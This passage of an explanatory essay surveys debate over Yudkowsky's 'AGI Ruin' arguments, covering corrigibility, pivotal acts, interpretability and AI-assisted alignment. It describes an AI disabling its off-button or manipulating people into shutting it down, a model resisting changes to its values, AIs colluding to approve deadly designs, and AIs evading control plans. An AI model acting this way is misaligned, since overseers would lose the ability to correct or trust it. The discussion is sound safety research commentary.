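Mowshowitz finds item 21 probably right, though he isn't sure of the reasoning. A false belief gets corrected only if it causes mistakes that affect the training score. He thinks item 22 is overconfident, because evolution's failure to make us want fitness is weak evidence that no simple core exists. An explicit desire for descendants would have been little use to animals that couldn't plan for them. He thinks the case for item 15 doesn't need evolution, since any system that gets much more capable will lose some properties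 its makers unknowingly relied on.

In disagreement 8, Christiano says Yudkowsky's reasoning about generalization is too sloppy to support several steps of inference, and that the questions are subtle and mostly open. In disagreement 10, he says Yudkowsky's confidence in sharp capability gains rests on bad arguments and a poorly applied comparison with primate evolution, though he doesn't explain there what is wrong with them.

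But Christiano accepts part of the asymmetry in item 21. He agrees that an AI can learn how the world works more robustly than it can learn a habit such as "generally being nice". Even an AI trained on nice behaviour would be more likely to learn to predict whatever process produced the data than to become nice. This matters most if capabilities jump suddenly, because developers would have no time to repair the alignment as it weakened.

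Byrnes also presents the opposite argument, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. He attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems and how much those systems will do on their own. He ends up mostly pessimistic.

### How wrong a goal has to be

Grace questions whether an AI will pursue goals single-mindedly enough for a wrong goal to be fatal. A perfect utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected value on one fixed measure, so it has a reason to control anything that might help. No physical system can do all the calculation this requires. Real systems fall between a thermostat and a maximizer, and many useful ones might stay near the thermostat. Grace imagines a household robot that tidies up by following a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway, and never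 looks for strange new ways to make the house tidier.

Buyers want AI that can take an objective and work out the steps, which pushes developers towards building maximizers. But if maximizers do harm whenever the objective is slightly wrong, buyers also have a reason to avoid them. Similarly, employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

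Some theorists expect an AI to turn itself into a maximizer by removing contradictions among its preferences. Grace's example is a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices a problem and decides to value oranges and pears equally, but its preferences are still circular. She suspects that such repairs usually help, but it isn't obvious that they end in a sensible goal.

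Grace's other objection is that slightly wrong values may be good enough. People's values differ, and most of us don't think it would be a catastrophe if someone else's values shaped the future. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile because leaving out one part, such as boredom, could produce a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that a face with no nose doesn't look human either, yet AI image generators, which learn faces from examples, make small errors and almost never leave out the nose. An AI may also care only about the near future. Someone trying to win a timed chess game, for example, has no use for a plan to take over the world.

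A face generator only has to produce typical faces, though. An AI acting on learned values might search for the outcome that scores highest on them, and an extensive search tends to find outcomes where the learned values are wrong. Small errors in those values are therefore safest if Grace is also right that AI systems won't maximize very hard. She also grants that an AI that understood its situation and only pretended to share our values could have almost any goal.

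### Corrigibility

A wrong goal matters less if people can correct it. "AGI Ruin" argues in item 23 that corrigibility, or accepting such correction, is unnatural for a consequentialist agent, which chooses actions by how well their expected results serve its goal.

Suppose an AI gets 1 point for delivering coffee and nothing otherwise, with a 10% chance that somebody shuts it down on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the off-button alone and 1 if it can disable the button without penalty, so it disables the button.

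We could try rewarding the AI for being shut down. With a reward of *r*, leaving the shutdown button alone is worth 0.9 + 0.1*r*. If *r* is 0.5, that comes to 0.95, which is less than the 1 the AI gets by disabling the button, so it still disables it. If *r* is 2, the AI can get 2 by making sure it is shut down, so it will press the button itself or, if it can't reach the button, perhaps alarm a person into pressing it. The AI is indifferent only when *r* is exactly 1.

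In *Corrigibility* (2015), a MIRI paper that Yudkowsky co-wrote, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proved general versions of both failures. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't prevent the press, doesn't cause it, builds only other agents that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. They knew of no design that met all five.

One approach they examined, utility indifference, sets the value of being shut down equal to the value of carrying on, like choosing *r* = 1. Arbital's *Utility indifference* defines the aim as also making the AI want to keep the shutdown button working, which indifference alone doesn't achieve. If the button breaks and repairing it lowers our coffee AI's utility by 0.01, the AI expects 1 if it ignores the fault and 0.99 if it repairs the button, so it ignores the fault.

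The paper also rejects two simpler fixes. One is to make the AI uncertain about what people want so that it keeps learning from them, but it will learn only in the way its makers specified. If they told it to maximize people's inner satisfaction, it might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The other is to penalize deception, but the penalty gives the AI a reason to look for ways of misleading people that it doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

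In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes turning one of the failures into a safety feature by building AI that wants to be shut down. If such an AI worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that it would manipulate people into shutting it down, a problem Goldstein considers less serious.

In disagreement 11, Christiano says MIRI's failure to find a formula is not much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because society has put very little effort into the problem and MIRI would fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. A mathematical construction from 2019 supports him somewhat, since it provably meets all five requirements, though only under explicit limiting conditions.

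The DeepMind raters mostly agreed with item 23 as written, but one rejected what they took to be Yudkowsky's underlying view, that everything tends towards pure consequentialism. Another thought developers could avoid building arbitrarily consequentialist systems. Mowshowitz points to people who argue their case within the rules and then accept removal from power, because they care more about how the decision is made than about winning. He admits this has limits, especially when the stakes are life and death.

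In item 24, Yudkowsky describes two approaches to alignment and says people fail to see that neither works because they confuse the two. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on ideal reflection, and could therefore safely ignore our attempts to stop it. He argues that this goal is too complicated to teach on the first critical try. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which would let people correct it or shut it down. He compares this to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps the subject and then asking it to believe that 222 + 222 = 555. Most DeepMind raters who commented on the item disagreed with it. The team says it works on corrigible systems and thinks the difficulties may be surmountable.

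### Alien minds and human text

In item 32, Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can make a powerful AI purely by training it to imitate human words, because words show so little of the thought behind them. He adds in item 33 that an AI's thoughts will be "utterly alien". In disagreement 20, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that imitating human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transforms the economy, and noted that developers can also combine imitation with training on results. They now do this routinely. Mowshowitz observes that people constantly model one another, so an AI that models people to imitate them isn't doing anything inhuman.

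In item 33 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky claims that AI doesn't think like humans. Christiano replies in his disagreement 22 that AI systems may understand roughly the same things we do, only slightly better or much faster. Pope expects AI to think similarly to humans because brains and language models both learn mainly by prediction, and the models learn from human text. The DeepMind raters' comments on item 33 ranged from agreeing with it for highly intelligent AI to disagreeing with it. If AI did think like us, its goals might still be unfriendly, but bad goals would be easier to recognize.

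Interpretability researchers look inside a network to find out what it is doing. Yudkowsky writes that we can't use their work to tell whether an AI is planning to kill us (item 25), that finding such a plan wouldn't show us how to build a safe AI (item 26), and that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches the AI to hide them (item 27). The DeepMind raters largely accepted the first point for 2022, though some expected progress, and one said that training against a detector might produce either a deceptive model or an aligned one. Christiano says Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and mostly doesn't know the field (disagreement 14). By 2022, interpretability researchers had told Mowshowitz that many of the neurons they looked at turned out to mean something. That is useful, but still far from being able to read an AI's plan. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin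 in 2026* finds that people now understand a little more of what goes on inside a network, and predicts faster progress, but leaves open whether it will be enough.

### Evidence from language models

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* compares the theory of corrigibility with the behaviour of the AI agents people now use. These agents take on all kinds of tasks, and when users change their instructions, they follow the new ones without trying to prevent the change. Commenters replied that today's systems aren't coherent enough to test the theory, and that they expect corrigibility to suffer as coherence grows. This reply is a fair defence of the coffee example, which is about a strict maximizer, but accepting it means accepting that AI can be very useful before the problem appears.

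The same reassessment found no sudden jump in capability by spring 2026, and its author expects gradual improvement to continue. One commenter wasn't surprised that AI research had produced no sharp turn yet, because people still had to supervise the work and models couldn't judge their own results over long periods.

The author could recall only one contrary published result. In experiments reported at the end of 2024, an Anthropic model tried to preserve its trained values when researchers set out to change them. The author calls this an extremely narrow demonstration because the researchers had to construct the situation, and guesses that the model was applying a learned habit of resisting misuse rather than protecting long-term interests of its own.

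Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. He thinks the arguments are good enough to justify his job, but not good enough to make him expect that outcome. Developers were then training models on tasks that lasted a week at most, which he thinks would teach them to seek short-term rewards rather than pursue ambitious plans over years. He also thinks the model in the Anthropic experiments was arguably doing what its training had taught it to do.

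If so, the experiments are less alarming as evidence of bad goals. They are still some evidence against corrigibility, because a corrigible AI has to accept changes even to values it thinks are good. Shah's point about short tasks will also weaken if developers train on longer ones. Although he expects capabilities to improve smoothly, he says a model's tendency to misbehave could change greatly from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects. Developers could then predict that a model would be more capable and still be surprised by how it behaved.

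## Pivotal acts, AI help with alignment research, and the charge that there is no plan

Yudkowsky argues in item 4 that if a developer decided not to build its next model for fear that it would behave in surprising ways, somebody else would soon build one. He expects five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Over time, groups with less and less computing power could do it too. If all the powerful developers held back, they would only delay this.

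Yudkowsky argues that even if a careful developer builds AGI first, it can't just make a weak, safe system and stop (item 5). A sponge is safe, but building one doesn't prevent a rival from destroying the world six months later. The developer therefore has to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that stops all its rivals (item 6). He denies that any such act is weak enough to be safe and still strong enough to work (item 7). An AI capable of a pivotal act could also kill everyone, and like a nuclear reactor core, it is safe only while its design keeps it so (item 9).

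His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't propose doing this, because tiny machines would have to hunt down chips all over the world, and he thinks that would be needlessly difficult to align. He uses the example as a slight overestimate of the power needed to stop all rivals, and tests alignment proposals by asking whether they could align a system that strong. All the pivotal acts he knows of are politically unacceptable, so he picked one that he could honestly say he wasn't advocating.

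### Who should stop dangerous projects

Andrew Critch accepts much of this in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. He denies that the first developer should shut the others down by force. He argues that a company will probably develop other startling capabilities before it has AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, who can then help regulate the technology.

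Much of Critch's post describes what such a plan would do to a company that held it for years. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions would stop cooperating with them. Once the team had a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to act before a competitor could stop it. Rivals would learn of the plan from staff who changed jobs, and would race harder out of fear. Critch does think humanity should be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for instance with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AGI companies to plan it.

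A commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts have considered governments but expect them to refuse. Saying that this is the United Nations' job, the commenter argued, doesn't help someone who can't persuade the United Nations to care. The real disagreement seems to be over whether governments can be persuaded to act, which is a question about politics more than about AI.

In disagreement 5 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that no single contribution has to be decisive, because aligned AI systems can reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI might have exploited to grow explosively. Critch's follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, similarly recommends many acts by many institutions, which requires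 more coordination but involves less extreme risk.

In Disagreement 6, Christiano argues that a company able to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, so states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond and how hard a secret takeover would be. He grants that getting governments to restrict computing by ordinary political means would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he still gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival. This objection is strong because someone who thinks the technical route will almost certainly fail needs only a small chance of political success to prefer politics.

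Item 6 was one of the items that the raters in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* disagreed with most. They accepted that the period of acute risk has to end, but not that a small group has to end it through one unilateral action. One rater thought the small group would be the people who wanted to build a tremendously ambitious AGI, while most of the world would support not building it. The raters were divided over items 5, 7 and 9, partly because some thought fairly narrow AI could help humans cooperate.

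Mowshowitz accepts item 6 but is less sure about item 7. He thinks people might manage a pivotal act without an AGI's help, and that anyone who thought of one would have good reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that none exists.

### Whether restraint only delays the problem

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt, with shared monitoring of the computing power needed for advanced AI and a ban on research into more powerful methods. This is consistent with item 4 of "AGI Ruin", where Yudkowsky wrote that the deadline lifts only if hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. But it relies on the kind of agreement he had seemed to dismiss. Christiano had preferred a political solution in 2022, while warning that such coordination has often failed even when the stakes were clear.

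Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave item 4 a small test in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from advancing the models to other projects, including alignment.

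*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks a very substantial amount of time, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

So Yudkowsky looks right about a single company acting alone, since rivals that close would soon overtake it. The gaps Amodei describes are even shorter than the two years in item 4, and they count against Mowshowitz's main doubt in 2022, that a leading group might stay well ahead through a secret insight or plain competence. But item 4 also covers all the powerful developers holding back together, and one company's delay can't test that case.

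Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused training for two weeks in 2026, after a hack involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such ad hoc decisions were a good first step, but that the whole industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. According to The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort of this kind.

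In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's earlier call for a way to slow or pause development was genuine. Amodei's legislative proposals do address verification. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include employee-level access for outside evaluators and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

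In 2022, most of the DeepMind raters who commented on item 4 marked it "unclear". One thought cooperation among Western companies was feasible and might be enough. The person who ran the survey later wrote that a year of progress on governance had made them somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation. But even a successful agreement might only buy time, in which case its value would depend on how much alignment research got done in that time.

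### Whether AI can do the alignment research

In disagreement 7, Christiano says that well before AI is catastrophically dangerous, it will be able to help with research by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. In disagreement 4, he says that "smart enough to improve itself" isn't a crucial threshold, because AI systems will get better at AI research gradually, much as human researchers do. He expects that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they can greatly speed up alignment research as well.

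AI help changes the outcome only if it speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up the development of dangerous AI, or if developers hold back the more dangerous work while alignment catches up. Suppose that solving alignment would take 20 years at today's pace and building a lethal AI would take 10. If AI makes both ten times faster, they take two years and one year, and alignment still comes too late. Christiano grants that AI help doesn't make the problem go away, but he argues that self-improving AI doesn't automatically get ahead of alignment research, because the same progress speeds up both.

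Yudkowsky doubts that an AI can be useful enough for this and still safe. In item 8, he argues that the methods an AI learns for problems we want solved also work on problems we don't want solved, just as anything that can drive red cars can drive blue ones. The DeepMind raters who commented agreed. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* objects that skills carry over somewhat, but not readily enough to support the conclusion about danger. A commenter answered that developers train on as many kinds of problems as they can so that skills will generalize, and that leaving out the dangerous problems won't stop an AI from learning the skills to solve them. The commenter seems right about alignment research, because an AI that can find flaws in a plan for controlling AI could use the same skill to evade the plan.

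AI might still become able to help with alignment research before it becomes good at manipulating people. Yudkowsky expects an AI capable of a pivotal act to be very good at manipulation too. In disagreement 25, Christiano says research ability could well come first, because developers mainly train for it and many AIs can work on it together with good tools. The DeepMind survey's organizer later observed that deception did seem to be lagging a little behind usefulness for alignment, but added that this could change. In published safety research, language models were already writing tests for other models and criticizing answers.

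In item 11, Yudkowsky adds that developers can't train an AI on a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, so it has to learn on cheap, safe tasks and then succeed at an enormous one. Christiano objects in disagreement 15 that developers will probably instead train AI systems on small tasks with quick feedback and combine those systems in large projects, at first alongside many people.

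Quick feedback is possible only where researchers can tell which attempt did better. Nobody has a score for whether a superintelligence would spare us.

### Checking what an AI proposes

Yudkowsky argues that no AI output could both save the world and be safe for people to rely on after checking it (item 30). His reasons are that a powerful AI will consider options we would never think of (item 28) and that its outputs take effect in a world we don't fully understand (item 29). Christiano answers in disagreement 19 that checking ideas is much easier than generating them in virtually every field. Two DeepMind raters also rejected item 30, one for this reason and one because it assumes a pivotal act. Another rater suggested that where we can't judge an action's consequences directly, we might judge the AI's reasoning.

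Mowshowitz gives the example of mathematics, where an AI could be vastly better than Terence Tao, one of the best living mathematicians, and Tao could still check its proofs and catch it cheating. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures in formal languages that let a computer check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI or even follow the argument. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem matches what they meant, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

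This strongly supports Christiano, but only where people can specify success exactly. Nobody knows how to state "this AI will never turn on us" as a theorem. A computer could check a proof that a network has some precise property, but the network could still be dangerous if that property wasn't the one that mattered. Most research lies between these extremes. People check a new engine or drug largely by trying it, and trying a superintelligence would be the first critical try. Mowshowitz himself counts nanotechnology among the areas where checking may not be much easier. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* guessed that people might need months or years to understand a GPU-burning machine well enough to know that it would attack only GPUs.

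Another option is to have AIs check one another. In item 35, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that secretly wants paperclips checking designs from an AI that secretly wants staples. They could agree to let a deadly design through and split the universe. He thinks superintelligences could make such deals by reasoning about each other's code, and that humans couldn't take part (item 34). He also thinks we couldn't safely lock a superintelligence in and just talk to it, because it would understand our minds better than we do (item 36).

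Christiano replies in disagreement 23 that early AI systems will be too messy for anyone, including the systems themselves, to learn much from reading their code. In disagreement 24 he says serious proposals don't depend on what the AIs would like to do, because developers can keep training until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to another's proposals. To refute this, Yudkowsky has to show both that the AIs would cooperate against us and that developers couldn't train useful critics anyway. One DeepMind rater accepted item 35 for sufficiently intelligent systems, while another doubted that it applied to debates between AIs. Yudkowsky may well be right about superintelligences and Christiano about early systems, in which case we need the early systems to finish enough alignment research before anyone builds a superintelligence.

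### The field and its missing plan

Items 37 to 43 are about people. Yudkowsky writes that young optimists usually take on a hard problem, fail, and become cynical veterans who can warn the next generation. He argues that the first real failure with AGI kills everyone, so researchers have to become cynical in advance (item 37). He says the AI safety field picks problems on which it can appear to succeed, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise (item 38). He doesn't know how to teach people to notice lethal difficulties on their own (item 39), and he thinks famous geniuses hired at $5 million each probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties are (item 40). He considers it a bad sign that nobody else had written his list (item 41). He says a world that was going to survive would have had a written plan decades ago (item 42) and would not have left the job of finding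 fatal flaws to "one tired guy with health problems" (item 43).

Christiano agrees that many alignment projects avoid the key difficulties and that no current plan is likely to work without a lot of revision. But he rejects Yudkowsky's account of how research works (disagreement 12). He recalls that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. In disagreement 13 he says Yudkowsky sees little reason to keep researching a technique if it doesn't solve the problem at once, although future researchers will be able to choose the details that make it work. He adds that Yudkowsky assumes future AIs will find clever ways to cause trouble, but doesn't assume future humans will be as clever in finding solutions.

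Christiano also thinks the list doesn't engage with the most serious hopes for alignment (disagreement 17). He says there are many such hopes and only some have to succeed (disagreement 21). He doesn't believe that worlds where humanity survives have the sort of plan Yudkowsky wants (disagreement 26), and he calls the list mainly rhetoric or teaching (disagreement 27). He offers, as a better example, a report from his organization, the Alignment Research Center, on getting an AI to reveal what it knows. He says the report describes at least ten difficulties as severe as Yudkowsky's, about half of which are also on the list.

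The DeepMind raters mostly disagreed with items 39 and 42. On item 41, one said they could have written the arguments they agreed with, and often had, but didn't find such a list particularly useful. These items are weak evidence of how hard alignment is, since a field can produce mostly mediocre work on an easy problem. The lack of a plan matters most if Yudkowsky is also right that important problems will stay hidden until the first critical try.

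Mowshowitz is harsher than Yudkowsky about the field. He thinks most attempts at AI safety end up making AI more capable, so the effort as a whole has probably done more harm than good so far. In his view, paying 25 people $200,000 each might be worse than doing nothing, while one genius given the same $5 million might at least fail harmlessly. But he has more faith than Yudkowsky in young optimists, who often solve problems their elders have given up on. He also points out that hardly anyone in any field has a plan that would survive Yudkowsky's scrutiny.

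*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, tries to estimate how much of the work on alignment is done. It uses a difficulty scale from Chris Olah of Anthropic that runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem (a famous open question in computer science) to impossible. The author had AI models estimate the effort behind each. Making steam engines safe took roughly 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and everything that led up to and included Apollo took about 3.5 million. Alignment has had between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years.

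The author guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done, and is probably harder than steam engine safety but easier than Apollo. If progress stayed proportional to effort, the whole job would take 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. The estimates of past effort behind that range came from different AI models and sometimes didn't overlap. The percentage is the author's judgement of how far the field has come since Yudkowsky's list. If alignment depends on an idea nobody has had yet, as P versus NP may, then person-years are of little use for estimating the work left. The author is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about the problem, but doesn't expect the work to be finished in time and doesn't trust AGI to align itself unsupervised. The essay recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, buying time.

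### How confident Yudkowsky should be

Overall, Christiano thinks Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but makes "confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He compares the dispute to one between two mathematicians with opposite intuitions about a theorem. Each may have earned those intuitions by proving similar theorems, but they have to write out a proof to settle the matter. Christiano argues that if the past twenty years support Yudkowsky's way of thinking, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions than people who don't share it, and he offers to compare predictions. A commenter who had debated Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who understood these ideas well enough to be so confident would find them easier to explain.

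Yudkowsky has since done better than Christiano on at least one prediction. He gave higher odds that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it happened. But the prediction was about how fast AI would improve, so its success is weak evidence about whether an AI's goals would be lethal.

Mowshowitz, who stresses that he doesn't work in AI safety, comes much closer to agreeing. He accepts that a powerful unsafe AGI kills everyone with no second chance, and that methods that work on weak systems will fail on strong ones. He is less sure that nobody else can do useful work or that researchers will never see inside the networks well enough, and least sure that rivals will follow so closely behind the leader. But he writes that even if all his hopeful doubts are correct, the probability of doom is unacceptably high and what people need to do is mostly the same.
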